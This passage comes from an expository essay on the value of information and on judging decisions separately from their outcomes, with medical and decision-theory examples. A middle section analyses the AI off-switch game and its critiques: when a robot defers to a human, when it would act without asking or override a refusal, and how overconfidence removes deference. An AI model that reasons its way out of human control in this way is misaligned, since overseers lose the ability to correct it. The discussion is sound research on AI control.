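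1. Someone who chooses now has to pick one act for all the findings. If *a*\* is the best such act, they get Σₖ *f*(*a*\*, *k*).
2. Someone who looks first can pick the best act for each finding, so they get Σₖ maxₐ *f*(*a*, *k*).
3. For every finding, the best act is at least as good as *a*\*, so maxₐ *f*(*a*, *k*) ≥ *f*(*a*\*, *k*). Adding these up shows that looking first is at least as good as choosing now.

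Someone who looks first can still do what they would have done without looking. Looking first is strictly better unless the same act is best whatever they find, as drug A is with the 90% test.

Before Good, Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in a note he never published, and Leonard Savage had proved one in 1954. Torsell draws attention to a neglected 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, who showed that someone making a series of bets can expect to gain at least as much with more information as with less.

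The theorem is about expectations, so it doesn't guarantee that looking will turn out well. If Jill follows the 99% test, she has a 1% chance of killing John, whereas drug A would have been safe. The theorem also depends on several assumptions:

- Looking costs no money, time or opportunity, and doesn't affect how well any of the acts would turn out.
- The agent maximizes expected utility.
- The agent is certain to *conditionalize*, which means that after learning E, their credence in any claim H will be their earlier credence in H given E. They are also certain to choose the best act afterwards.
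- The possible findings don't overlap, and the agent learns exactly which one occurred.

Ahmed and Salow argue in *Don't Look Now* that the last assumption can fail. Imagine a clock with one hand, no markings and 60 possible positions. A glance tells you where the hand is only to within one position. If it is at 53, you learn that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those numbers are even, so the glance makes it two-thirds likely that the position is even when it is odd. If the position is even, the glance misleads you in the same way.

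Now suppose you can pay 60 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the number is odd, or 60 cents for one that pays $1 if it is even. Before you look, each bet is worth only 50 cents, so you should buy neither. After looking, you would buy whichever bet is going to lose. Knowing this, you should prefer not to look.

Ahmed and Salow answer the objection that people can always tell what their evidence is. They argue that if you knew you had learned exactly "52, 53 or 54", you could work out that the hand was at 53. Nobody could learn the exact position from such a glance, so you must not know exactly what you have learned. They don't claim that this is beyond dispute, but they say that if Good's theorem depends on settling the matter, it is not the truism it seems to be.

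Their other counterexample concerns attitudes to risk. Someone will draw a number from 1 to 100. Many people would take a 10% chance of $5 million over an 11% chance of $1 million. Many of them would also take $1 million for certain over a gamble that pays $5 million on ten of the numbers, $1 million on 89 and nothing on one. The prizes can be assigned to numbers so that the two choices offer the same options if the draw is 11 or lower, and what people choose makes no difference if it is higher. If these people first learned that the draw was 11 or lower, they would face the same decision in both cases, so they would have to be willing to reverse at least one of their preferences. In the choice where they would reverse, finding out first could only lead them to an option they now reject.

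Standard decision theory forbids this pattern of preferences, but Buchak's theory, which gives extra weight to worse results, permits it. Decision rules that use sets of probabilities can also make free information look harmful, as in the earlier case where someone would pay not to hear from a friend.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds that no real agent can be sure it will conditionalize. Exact conditionalization is computationally intractable in general, and any physical reasoner can malfunction. If an agent has any chance of updating wrongly, it should refuse free evidence in at least one possible choice.

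These exceptions don't affect Jill's blood test, because the laboratory will report B or C and she can read the result. They matter more when evidence is easy to misread, or when people have attitudes to risk that expected utility theory doesn't allow.

### Checking what one already knows

If knowing something gives it a probability of 1, as knowledge-based decision theory implies, then checking it can't change the decision and has no value. Some philosophers accept this. Hawthorne and Stanley see some merit in the idea that a person who knows they turned off the coffee pot shouldn't go back to check. Jane Friedman holds that people ought not to investigate a question when they know the answer. But the surgeon in Brown's example seems to know which kidney to remove and still ought to read the records.

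Weatherson argues that people can have good reasons to inquire into what they already know. In one example, Florian weighs his coffee beans on an excellent scale and wonders whether it still works. He can't check it by comparing its reading of 24 grams with the weight of the beans, because he knows that weight from the same scale. He needs another scale, and even a slightly worse one will do. Checking a belief requires a method that would probably give a different answer if the belief were false. A belief can be knowledge without being based on such a method, so checking can add something even when one already knows.

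Other reasons have less to do with error. An inspector may have to make a random visit to a business he inspected a few days ago, although he knows everything there is in order. A scientist convinced by a theory's elegance still needs data to persuade other scientists. Someone who knows from a trusted friend that eating meat is wrong may think the question through again to understand why.

In all these cases, the inquirer could end the inquiry at once by using what they know as a premise. Weatherson thinks this would be a mistake because it would defeat the purpose of the inquiry, which is to look at the question in some other way. His objection isn't that the premise might be false.

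This could explain why the surgeon should read the records even if she knows which kidney is diseased. The records are independent of her memory, and a rule that surgeons always check will save more patients than letting each surgeon decide when to check. Still, the obvious reason for her to check is that she might be wrong. Weatherson can accommodate this because he thinks knowledge depends on what someone is trying to find out. On his view, a belief stops being knowledge if the possibility that it's false makes it irrational to start the present inquiry from it. This can happen even when the stakes are low, if checking is easy enough. He could therefore say that the surgeon, with the records beside her, doesn't know which kidney to remove.

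As with the train to Foxboro, Jill can decide whether to check without settling what she knows. In the earlier case where she has only her colleague's report, there is a 1% chance that the tablet is worth 0 instead of 9. If it is worth 0, checking would let her switch to the injection, which is worth 6, so checking is worth 0.01 × 6 = 0.06. If the stakes were a hundred times larger, checking would be worth 6. In either case, she should check if doing so is worth more than the time it takes.

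### Letting someone else decide

People can also benefit from information that they never learn. Ahmed and Salow propose replacing Good's theorem with a principle called *Conditionality*, which doesn't mention learning. Under this principle, a rational agent should make their action depend on the true answer to a question whenever they can do so freely. For example, you might program a computer to bet on heads if a coin is made of one metal and on tails if it is made of another, without finding out which metal it is. You can't expect to do worse this way, because you could also program the computer to bet on heads in both cases.

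Handing a decision to someone who knows more can work in the same way. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses this idea to study when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot's only aim is to do what is best for the person, but it isn't sure what that is. It can act at once without asking, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or propose the act and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

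Suppose a robot is considering an act that is equally likely to be worth +10 or −6. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−6) = 2. If the robot instead defers to a person who always knows which it is and chooses correctly, the act goes ahead only when it is good, so deferring has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. The robot gains 3 by deferring, which is the expected harm that the person prevents (0.5 × 6).

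Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfectly rational person is never worse for a robot than the alternatives. Deferring is strictly better if the robot thinks the act might be good and might be bad, even if it is almost sure the act is good, although it then gains very little by asking. They compare the result to the theorem that information never has a negative expected value, since the robot learns from the person's choice whether the act is worth doing.

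People make mistakes, however. If the person makes the wrong choice at rate *e*, deferring is worth 0.5 × (1 − *e*) × 10 + 0.5 × *e* × (−6) = 5 − 8*e*, because the robot gets 10 when the person allows a good act and −6 when the person allows a bad one. Deferring is better than acting as long as *e* is below 0.375. If the person chooses at random, deferring is worth only 1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

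Their own model of error is more realistic because mistakes are less likely when more is at stake. The person allows an act worth U with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable person. If β is 4, the person allows the good act about 92% of the time and the bad one about 18% of the time, which makes deferring worth about 4.1. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the results to any pattern of human error and any beliefs the robot might have, on the grounds that the original assumptions about both are usually unrealistic.

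### Objections to the off-switch game

Neth argues that deferring differs from learning. A robot that defers has to accept the person's decision, whereas one that only learns the person's answer can still act after hearing "no". In terms of Conditionality, deferring fixes how the act depends on the person's answer.

In the example above, the probability that the act is good after a refusal is *e*, so going ahead anyway is worth 10*e* − 6(1 − *e*) = 16*e* − 6. This is positive when *e* is above 0.375, which is also where deferring becomes worse than acting. At an error rate of 40%, deferring is worth 1.8, while a robot that listened but kept the final say would get 2, because it would act whatever the person said. Good's theorem still holds, since listening does no harm, but the person no longer controls the robot.

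A robot that starts out confident will tolerate far fewer misleading answers before it stops deferring. In Neth's example, an AI assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book Alice a hotel. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely, so booking at once has an expected value of 40. Asking is worth 40.5 if Alice's answer is always correct, but if her answers are misleading more than about 1.2% of the time, Rob does better to book without asking. An answer could be misleading because Alice lies or deceives herself about what she wants, or because Rob mishears her. For any error rate above zero, there is some level of confidence at which Rob won't defer. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise observes that a robot has less reason to defer if it is too certain what a person wants and knows that the person is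 irrational.

Neth accepts that a well-informed robot shouldn't defer to someone who is likely to be wrong, provided the robot's initial probabilities are reasonable. But the game was supposed to show how people could keep control of a robot without first specifying exactly what they value. If deferring depends on the robot's initial probabilities, its designers have to get those right instead, which may be just as hard.

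Suppose the robot whose act is worth either +10 or −6 can defer to a person who is wrong 40% of the time. The robot estimates that acting is worth 0.2 more than deferring. If its designers have evidence that such acts are good only 20% of the time, they estimate that acting is worth −2.8 and deferring about −0.7, so acting is worse by about 2.1. The robot's judgement is only as reliable as its probabilities, so the designers have a strong reason to make it defer even when it calculates that it shouldn't.

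Neth also argues against building AI systems that never consider that people might mislead them. These systems would be poor at many tasks that require an accurate view of human psychology, such as playing the negotiation game Diplomacy.

A different objection is that the robot may know things the person doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give an example in which an AI has code for deleting some files. The person's computer runs either version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and the code works on only one of them. All four combinations are equally likely. Only the person knows the version, and only the AI knows which version the code fits:

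| Operating system | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always asks, the person should refuse on version 1.0, where running unknown code is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it is worth 2. The average value is then 1. It rises to 7/4 if the AI asks only about code written for 2.0 and runs code written for 1.0 without asking, because code for 1.0 can at worst fail harmlessly. Here the AI should sometimes act without asking even though the person is perfectly rational and wants the same thing as the AI.

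Giving the person more information doesn't always fix this. Garber and colleagues prove that it can make the AI defer *less*, and so can giving the AI less information or letting the two exchange short messages. There is no simple rule when each knows something the other doesn't, but the AI can always defer without loss if the person knows everything it knows, and it never needs to defer if it knows everything the person knows.

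The original game also assumes that asking itself loses no value and that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. If asking reduces the expected value by *c*, the robot in the earlier example should defer only if 5 − 8*e* − *c* is more than 2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. They also warn against making robots as uncertain as possible to keep them obedient, because a robot with no idea what people want can't choose useful acts to propose.

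### Whether AI systems ask about what matters

An AI system that is willing to ask questions still has to choose which ones. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests this with Ask2Decide, a benchmark of 43 planning tasks such as routing vehicles and assigning nurses. An AI agent gets a request and incomplete records. An operator, usually simulated, knows facts missing from the records but answers only questions about specific things. The operator will say when vehicle 1 has to be back if the agent asks that, but gives no useful reply to "Are there any other constraints?"

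The researchers score each missing fact by how much damage not knowing it could do. They first define the *loss* of a plan, which is 0 if the plan is the best possible and 1 if nobody could carry it out. Otherwise it is the fraction by which the plan falls short of the best one, up to a maximum of 1. For each missing fact, a computer program finds the plan whose loss is smallest in its worse case, given that the fact may or may not hold:

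regret of a fact = min over plans of max(loss if the fact doesn't hold, loss if it does)

If the same plan is best whatever the answer, the regret is 0 and asking can't improve the decision. This can be true even when the answer greatly affects the result. In a candy-making task, the true price of glucose syrup reduces the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but doesn't change the best blend. The price of maltose does change the best blend, and its regret is 0.093.

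As with Jill's pair of tests, the value of one fact can depend on what else the agent knows. In a ride-scheduling task, not knowing about a 25-minute limit on each ride has a regret of 0 for an agent that knows only the records, but 0.141 for one that knows all the other missing facts. For the vehicle 1 deadline, the regret instead falls from 0.353 to 0.007.

Many tasks also include *twins*, facts that sound as important as the relevant ones but don't change the best plan. An agent that works out what matters should ask about the relevant facts more often than about their twins.

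Tang and colleagues tested four models: GLM-5.3 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. When the models had all the facts from the start, 5–28% of their plans were impossible to carry out, compared with 58–98% of their first plans when they had to ask for facts. The average loss rose from 0.03–0.26 to 0.60–0.98. GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost no questions. The other three learned 39–52% of the relevant facts before submitting a plan, compared with 32–41% of the twins. This small preference for relevant facts disappeared in the 17 largest tasks that the researchers could solve exactly. In those tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked roughly 11 questions each time but learned 37% of the relevant facts and 39% of the twins.

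The models recovered somewhat when they could revise a rejected plan up to twice, with average loss falling to 0.42–0.62. Even GLM-5.3 Flash improved from 0.98 to 0.62, so a good final plan is weak evidence that a model asked good questions. The results also depend on how the operator is simulated. In 79 sessions with 19 human participants, 43% of people's replies to a wrong plan left out the fact that would have corrected it. A standard simulated operator left it out only 7% of the time, so the researchers built a new one that behaves more like the participants. The main comparison used a single run of each task.

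These results show clearly that missing information causes most of the failures, since the same models plan much better when they have it. The comparison with twins is harder to interpret. Regret isn't weighted by probability, so a fact that is very unlikely to hold counts as much as one that probably does. It also usually compares the value in the records with the true value, which the agent doesn't know in advance. In the ride-scheduling task, vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40, which doesn't affect the best plan, but an earlier deadline might have. So asking about the deadline could be reasonable even though the answer turned out to be useless.

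### Advice that stops people from asking

People who get advice from an AI system also have to decide whether to find out more. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) shows mathematically that accurate advice can lead a perfectly rational person to make worse decisions, because it discourages them from looking further.

In their example, a patient has a 30% chance of being in a mild condition, where treatment is worth 1, and a 10% chance of being in a severe one, where it is worth 3. In the remaining 60% of cases, treatment does harm and is worth −3. Not treating is always worth 0. Without any tests, treating would be worth −1.2 on average, so the doctor wouldn't treat. But the doctor can order tests, which cost more the more they reduce uncertainty. The best strategy is to do some testing. The resulting decisions are worth 0.364 on average and the tests cost 0.244, for a net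 value of 0.120.

Now suppose the doctor learns for certain from an AI system whether each patient is severely ill. The doctor treats those who are. The others are either mildly ill or would be harmed by treatment, and finding the mildly ill among them is no longer worth the testing, so the doctor stops testing and treats none of them. The decisions are worth 0.1 × 3 = 0.300, about 17.6% less than before.

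The advice has made things worse if we count only the patients' results, which have fallen. If we also count the doctor's testing costs, the total has risen from 0.120 to 0.300, as one would expect from free information. With a different measure of cost, Chen and colleagues find that advice can lower both figures. This is consistent with Good's theorem because the advice in their model isn't really free. The cost of a test depends on what the doctor already believes, so advice can make later tests more costly.

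Advice never worsens decisions in this model if there are only two conditions. With more conditions, it can worsen them by drawing attention to the wrong distinctions. In another example, a person sorts cases into three important categories and one routine category. Advice that a case is probably routine leads them to put less effort into telling the important categories apart, and the average quality of their decisions falls slightly, from 4.594 to 4.567.

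These results are about ideal reasoners and don't measure how real doctors behave. But they give hospitals a reason to record whether doctors who receive AI advice still order follow-up tests, as well as whether the advice is accurate. Chen and colleagues prove that whenever some advice would worsen decisions, there is a way to make advice gradually more informative that worsens decisions before improving them. In the treatment example, advice that identified the patient's exact condition would raise the value of the decisions to 0.6, since the doctor would then treat every patient who could benefit.

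## Judging a decision apart from its result

A good bet can turn out badly. If the chooser's evidence justified the bet, a bad result doesn't undo the justification, because nobody could have taken the result into account when choosing. Nor does a lucky result justify a reckless choice. Decisions and results can therefore combine in four ways:

| Decision | Result | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Jill prescribes drug A, and most of John's rash clears up. |
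| Good | Bad | A surgeon performs an operation that is worth its 10% risk of death, and the patient dies. |
| Bad | Good | A doctor who can't tell B from C prescribes B on a hunch, and it cures John. |
| Bad | Bad | The same doctor prescribes C on a hunch, and it kills John. |

The two hunches differ only in luck. With the lucky one, John gets a better result than Jill, so anyone who graded the doctors by their results would rank Jill below him.

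### Choosing which shots to take

The philosopher Ernest Sosa distinguishes success from skill, and both from good judgement about when to try. His account covers any attempt that has an aim, and his main illustration is archery. As Greco explains in a review of Sosa's 2021 book *Epistemic Explanations*, a shot is *accurate* if it hits the target, *adroit* if it is skilled, and *apt* if it hits because it is skilled. If one gust of wind blows a skilled shot off course and another blows it back, the shot is accurate and adroit but not apt.

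Sosa's archer, Diana, is hunting, so she also has to choose which shots to take. *What is reasonable doubt?* (Mace and Simion, 2024) describes her aim as shooting if and only if the shot would be apt. She can fail by taking a shot that is too risky, or by passing up one she would have made. Gambling on drug B is like taking the risky shot, while refusing to prescribe anything for fear that drug A won't work is like passing up an easy one. Sosa calls a shot *fully apt* if Diana judges the risk well and this judgement guides her to an apt shot.

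Full aptness is too demanding a test of a decision, because a shot has to hit to be fully apt. If Diana picks an easy target and a freak gust carries her arrow away, she still chose well. We should judge her decision by how competently she chose.

Whether a choice is good also depends on what is at stake. Suppose Diana has a 20% chance of hitting a deer worth 50 to her, and will lose an arrow worth 1 if she misses. The shot is worth 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × (−1) = 9.2 on average, so it is a good bet if nothing better is in range, even though she will probably miss. Sosa partly allows for this by letting the reliability a shot needs vary with the circumstances, such as the time left in a basketball game. But his framework takes the aim itself for granted. Schechter notes in *Aiming at Aptness* that even an assassin's shot can be fully apt, and worries that aiming at aptness is too self-directed. Jill,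 for example, should care about John's recovery rather than whether she deserves credit for it.

J. Adam Carter objects to Sosa's treatment of guessing. In Sosa's example, someone having an eye exam reaches letters so small that they think they are guessing, but they get every letter right, year after year. Sosa says this person has a basic kind of knowledge of the letters. He compares them to a basketball player who shoots from just inside his reliable range without knowing where it ends, and to Diana when she hits a rabbit in twilight fog after drinking a lot of wine, despite thinking she has little chance.

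In *Sosa on Knowledge, Judgment and Guessing*, Carter replies that these cases differ. The basketball player has no opinion about whether he is in range, but Diana believes that her shot is unreliable, and the person at the eye exam has a similar doubt. Someone who knowingly guesses accepts a higher risk of error than knowledge allows. Carter concludes that the guesser doesn't know what the letters are, although the guesses can still be apt.

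Even a success that comes from skill may not reflect a good choice. Whether it was sensible for Diana to take a shot she expected to miss depends on what she had reason to think about her chances and what she stood to lose. Guessing can also be a good bet. Carter mentions a starving traveler at a fork where only one road leads to food and water. The traveler doesn't know which road is right, but can know that picking one is better than staying put.

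Another objection concerns risks that a chooser has no reason to look for. In *Hoops and Barns*, Kelp, Boult and colleagues (2017) argue that on Sosa's account a fully apt shot has to be safe, meaning it couldn't easily have failed. They imagine a basketball player who knows his range, judges the risk well and scores. An angry fan had thrown a tomato that would have made the player miss, but a man in the next row happened to stand up and it hit him instead. The shot wasn't safe, so on Sosa's account it wasn't fully apt. Yet a coach couldn't fault the player for taking it, and could reasonably criticize a player who turned around to check for tomato throwers before every shot.

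Kelp and colleagues suggest that a shot can be fully apt if the only threats to it are of a negligible kind. This would cause a problem elsewhere in Sosa's theory, because he uses the safety requirement to explain why a driver who happens to look at the only real barn in an area full of fakes doesn't know that it is a barn. According to Greco, Sosa holds in his 2021 book that people may assume background conditions, such as working stadium lights, unless something indicates otherwise. That seems right for decisions. The player's choice to shoot would have been no worse if the tomato had hit and he had missed.

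### Outcome bias

People find it hard to ignore results when judging decisions. *Outcome bias* is rating a decision better or worse because of a result the decider could not have foreseen. Baron and Hershey (1988) tested for it in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* by giving people all the relevant information the decider had, plus the result.

In one experiment, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. When his doctor went ahead and the operation succeeded, the average rating was 0.85. When the man died, it was −0.05. Across seven matched pairs of cases, decisions that succeeded scored an average of 0.70 points higher than those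 that failed. The same students rated both versions of each case, and many said they remembered their first answer and repeated it, which probably made the difference smaller.

Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether they should have taken the results into account. Seven said no, but those seven still showed the bias.

A second experiment, with 41 students and a scale from −30 to 30, found differences of 3.5 to 5 points. A third used bets instead of medical decisions, so that students would have no reason to suspect that the decider had extra information. In one case, a man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. The students rated his decision to gamble 7.5 on average if he won and −6.5 if he lost. Even when he took the $200, the result of the gamble he had turned down affected the rating, which was 15.1 if he would have lost and 9.3 if he would have won.

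Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. They measured the size of the bias by Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which is a measure of how much individual ratings vary:

| Who decided | 1988: success, failure | 1988: *d* | 2023: success, failure | 2023: *d* |
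|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 0.85, −0.05 | 0.53 | 1.81, 0.45 | 1.10 |
| Patient | 1.00, 0.75 | 0.21 | 1.76, 0.90 | 0.77 |

The designs differ, so the two values of *d* in each row aren't strictly comparable, but the later study leaves little doubt that the bias is real. The bias also appeared among the 44 people who said that results shouldn't count (*d* = 0.64). Most of the others thought that results *should* count, and the average rating of the results' importance was above 4 out of 5. These people may rate a decision lower after a death because they think results are part of what makes a decision good, so reminding them to ignore the result would not be enough to change their ratings.

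Other studies show the same effect. *Differences in decisions affected by cognitive biases* found a *d* of 0.73 among 409 people. In *Twin-2K-500* (2025), more than 2,000 people rated the doctor's decision to operate 1.66 on average after a success and 0.88 after a death. That study also varied the stated risk of death between 8% and 2%, so it is a less clean test of the outcome's effect.

Experts show the bias too. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?*, 62 supervisors of trainee family doctors scored diagnostic decisions out of 10. Each case had two versions, which differed only in a final sentence about how the patient fared. The average score was 6.26 when the patient did well and 5.25 when the patient did badly. A score of 5 or below counts as insufficient, so an unlucky outcome could leave a trainee close to failing.

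### Do people judge AI decisions more by their results?

In *How Humans Judge Machines*, Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues (2021) asked Americans to imagine that a tsunami was approaching a town of 10,000 people. The decision-maker, either a politician or an algorithm, could try to evacuate everyone, with a 50% chance of success, or save half the town for certain. Both options save 5,000 people on average. Between 150 and 200 people judged each version.

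When the gamble failed, people rated the algorithm's decision as more harmful and less moral than the politician's identical one. They also thought less of the algorithm than of the politician when the gamble succeeded, but judged the two about equally moral when they chose the safe option. People therefore seem to dislike an algorithm gambling with lives, whether or not the gamble succeeds. A larger drop in ratings from success to failure for the algorithm than for the politician would be better evidence that results matter more when people judge algorithms.

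Hidalgo and colleagues also conclude from dozens of scenarios that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. Hidalgo describes the statistical model behind this conclusion in Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*. How wrong a machine's action seems depends almost entirely on how much harm people see in it. How wrong a human's action seems depends on that harm multiplied by how intentional the action seems, so people forgive humans more readily for accidents. This is a useful finding about accidents, but the model uses people's ratings of harm, which aren't the same as results. It also compares different scenarios, so it can't isolate the effect of luck on judgements of a single decision.

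*Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) varied the result of a decision separately from what the decider knew. In its story, Jarvis manages potato fields and uses a fertilizer that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis is an employee, a company or a robot, and either knows about the pollution or doesn't. Then either heavy rain dilutes the fertilizer and nobody gets ill, or a dry season leaves many people with serious health problems. Among 513 participants, what Jarvis knew had by far the largest effect on how wrong the action seemed, while the result had only a small effect. The effect of knowledge was similar for the employee, the company and the robot. So people at least sometimes judge a machine's action by what it knew as well as by what happened.

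Some studies even find that people are more lenient when a machine is involved. In six experiments described by HKUST (2026), more than 2,500 people imagined a workplace dispute with a bonus or promotion at stake. They accepted decisions against them more readily from an AI system than from a human manager. *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021) found that people judge someone who delegates a task less harshly for a bad result if a machine caused it, but that using a machine makes no difference when the result is good. But *The AI Double Standard* (2024) cites several studies in which people blamed self-driving cars more than humans for accidents. People's judgements seem to depend on the kind of decision and the kind of harm, and the evidence doesn't support a general rule that people judge AI decisions more by their results than human decisions.

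### What results do show

Results can still help us judge decisions. Baron and Hershey point out that when we don't know what the decider knew, the result can be evidence of it. If all we know about a launch is that the spacecraft blew up, it is reasonable to suspect that someone decided badly. Results can also show how likely different outcomes are, which helps with later decisions of the same kind.

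One result usually shows very little. Suppose a hospital's policy for choosing treatments succeeds either 60% or 50% of the time, and at first you think the two rates are equally likely. After one success, you should be about 55% confident that the rate is 60%, and after one failure, about 44%. If you instead saw 60 successes in 100 cases, you should be about 88% confident.

Now suppose the hospital wants to compare two policies without knowing either success rate. A common standard is 5% significance and 80% power. This means that if the policies are equally good, the test has a 5% chance of wrongly finding a difference, and if they differ by the stated amount, it has an 80% chance of detecting this. These percentages correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula for the number of decisions needed under each policy:

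*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385

The hospital needs about 385 decisions under each policy, or 770 in all. To tell 55% from 50%, it would need about 1,560 under each. The cases also have to be comparable, since a policy used on sicker patients will look worse than it is.

Counting successes can mislead even with plenty of data. A householder who goes uninsured is better off in 99 years out of 100, so a success rate would favor the worse choice. Comparing average results is better, but rare losses make this slow. If the yearly risk of losing 10,000 is 1% and insurance costs 50 a year, it would take about 2,000 years of household records, by the same standard, to show that going uninsured loses more on average than the premium.

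Repeated bad results can show that a stated risk was wrong much sooner if that risk was very low. Suppose Jill's only evidence about the tablet is her colleague's report that it carries a 2% risk of a severe reaction, and there is a 1% chance that the report is wrong and the true risk is 20%. A reaction is ten times as likely if the report is wrong, so a reaction in the first patient raises the chance of a mistake from 1% to about 9%. A second reaction in a row raises it to about 50%, and a third to about 91%.

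After two reactions, the tablet is worth only about 4.5 on average, so Jill should switch to the injection, which is worth 6. Her first prescription was still a good bet given what she knew then. If she kept giving the tablet after the third reaction, that would be a bad decision even if the next patient recovered.

### Settling what the agent knew before looking at the result

An evaluator who knows the result will find it hard to reconstruct how things looked beforehand. Baron and Hershey describe a 1975 experiment by Baruch Fischhoff that demonstrated *hindsight bias*, in which people who knew how a situation had turned out overestimated how likely that result would have seemed to people who didn't know. Outcome bias is different because it can affect ratings even when everyone agrees on the probabilities, but the two can combine. An evaluator may exaggerate how foreseeable a death was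 and also mark the decision down because the death occurred.

The evaluator should first write down the options, what the decider knew about each, and how good or bad the possible results would be. The evaluator can do the same for an AI system by recording what information it had when it acted.

The list should also include what the decider could easily have learned. Otherwise, people could excuse any bad decision by staying ignorant. Jill had the trial data in her file and a minute to spare, so she should have checked her colleague's sum. But a doctor makes no mistake by skipping a blood test if the expected harm to John of waiting for it outweighs the test's expected benefit, even if the test would have identified his cure. If the expected benefit is greater, skipping the test is a mistake even if drug A works well.

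Knowing the result makes it harder to judge a decision fairly. Baron and Hershey suggest that a death on the operating table draws attention to the arguments against operating. The death can also make the check that would have prevented it look obvious, although the doctor may have had dozens of possible checks and no reason to pick that one. Estimating beforehand how useful each check would be and how long it would take guards against this.

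Medical malpractice law uses a similar standard. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* describes an experiment in which laypeople acted as jurors and doctors acted as medical experts. The researchers told them that the doctor's treatment decision had made the patient worse, so they had to judge only whether other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision in the same or similar circumstances. Under this test, a doctor can cause harm without being liable. But patients rarely sue over treatments that worked, so real jurors know from the start that something went wrong. An expert witness could still assess the doctor's decision from the earlier records before learning what happened to the patient.

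## Testing how well AI systems decide with partial information

Someone testing an AI system can collect thousands of decisions, whereas an expert witness assesses one at a time. The tester can also present the same case again with different stakes to see whether the choice changes, but still has to decide what to compare each choice with.

Suppose an AI system has to choose a drug for John on the evidence Jill had, and B happens to be the cure. The tester also asks the system how likely B is to be the cure. The tester could score the choice by its result, by an answer key made with full information, by a key made with only the information the system had, or by whether it fits the system's own stated probability and the stakes:

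| Choice | Stated chance that B is the cure | Result | Full-information key | Available-information key | Fits the stated chance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 8 | Wrong | Right | Yes |
| B | 50% | 10 | Right | Wrong | No |
| B | 99% | 10 | Right | Wrong | Yes |
| A | 99% | 8 | Wrong | Right | No |

As with human doctors, scoring by results rewards luck, and it can take hundreds of comparable cases to separate luck from good judgement.

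A tester with a full-information key, such as a list of each patient's true diagnosis, doesn't have to wait for results. But a tester using this key would mark A wrong, even though A is the only sensible choice given Jill's evidence.

An answer key based on the available information gives the right result here. Making one requires working out which probabilities the evidence supports and how good each result would be. Under this key, the system in the last row also passes, even though it chose A after giving B a 99% chance of being the cure. By the system's own estimate, B was worth 8.9 and A only 8.

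Comparing a system's choices with its stated probabilities would catch that mistake without anyone knowing the right answers. But a system that is 99% confident in B for no good reason would pass, because its choices are consistent with its probabilities. It is still badly informed, and would kill John in about half of such cases.

### When nobody observes whether a decision was right

Sometimes even the results of a decision stay uncertain. For example, an AI agent might rewrite part of a program to make it run faster. Whether the change helps users on average depends on how they will use the program, which testers can only sample. *Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth* (Cho, Lindon and Kallus, 2026) shows how to bound the share of an agent's changes that were correct in such cases.

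They use *e-values*, which work like fair bets. To test the claim that a coin is fair, you start with 1 and multiply it by 1.5 after each head and by 0.5 after each tail. If the claim is true, you gain nothing on average, because 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1. Ten heads and two tails would bring you to about 14, which is evidence against the claim. With a fair coin, the chance of ever reaching 100 is at most 1 in 100, however long you play. A tester can therefore stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough, whereas stopping this way would invalidate many standard tests.

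Cho and colleagues calculate two e-values for each change, one against the claim that it was correct and one against the claim that it wasn't. They combine these into upper and lower bounds on the share of correct changes. The bounds stay valid even when an agent's later changes depend on how the earlier ones turned out.

In one case study, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were each asked for up to 50 changes that would speed up NetworkX, a Python library for analyzing networks. The code was timed before and after each change on generated networks that the agents couldn't see. Testing stopped when either e-value reached 100, or after 150 comparisons. Counting a change as correct if it cut average running time by at least 5%, the estimated lower bound on the rate of correct changes was about 0.15 for Opus, and the upper bound was 0.11 for Haiku. This suggests that Opus made useful changes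 more often, though the study covers only one task.

The method removes much of the luck in measuring a change, but it still scores the change by its result, not by what the agent had reason to expect. Suppose an agent tries ten experiments that take little effort and are easy to undo, and one of them halves the running time. All ten may have been good bets, but only one counts as correct. Cho and colleagues' framework lets a tester count only the changes that the agent decided to keep, which would be fairer to this agent, but their case study counted every change.

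### Answer keys that reward guessing

A full-information key can also encourage bad decisions. Suppose a test gives 1 point for naming the best drug and 0 for anything else. Prescribing A always scores 0, while picking B or C at random scores 0.5 on average, so the test rewards risking John's life.

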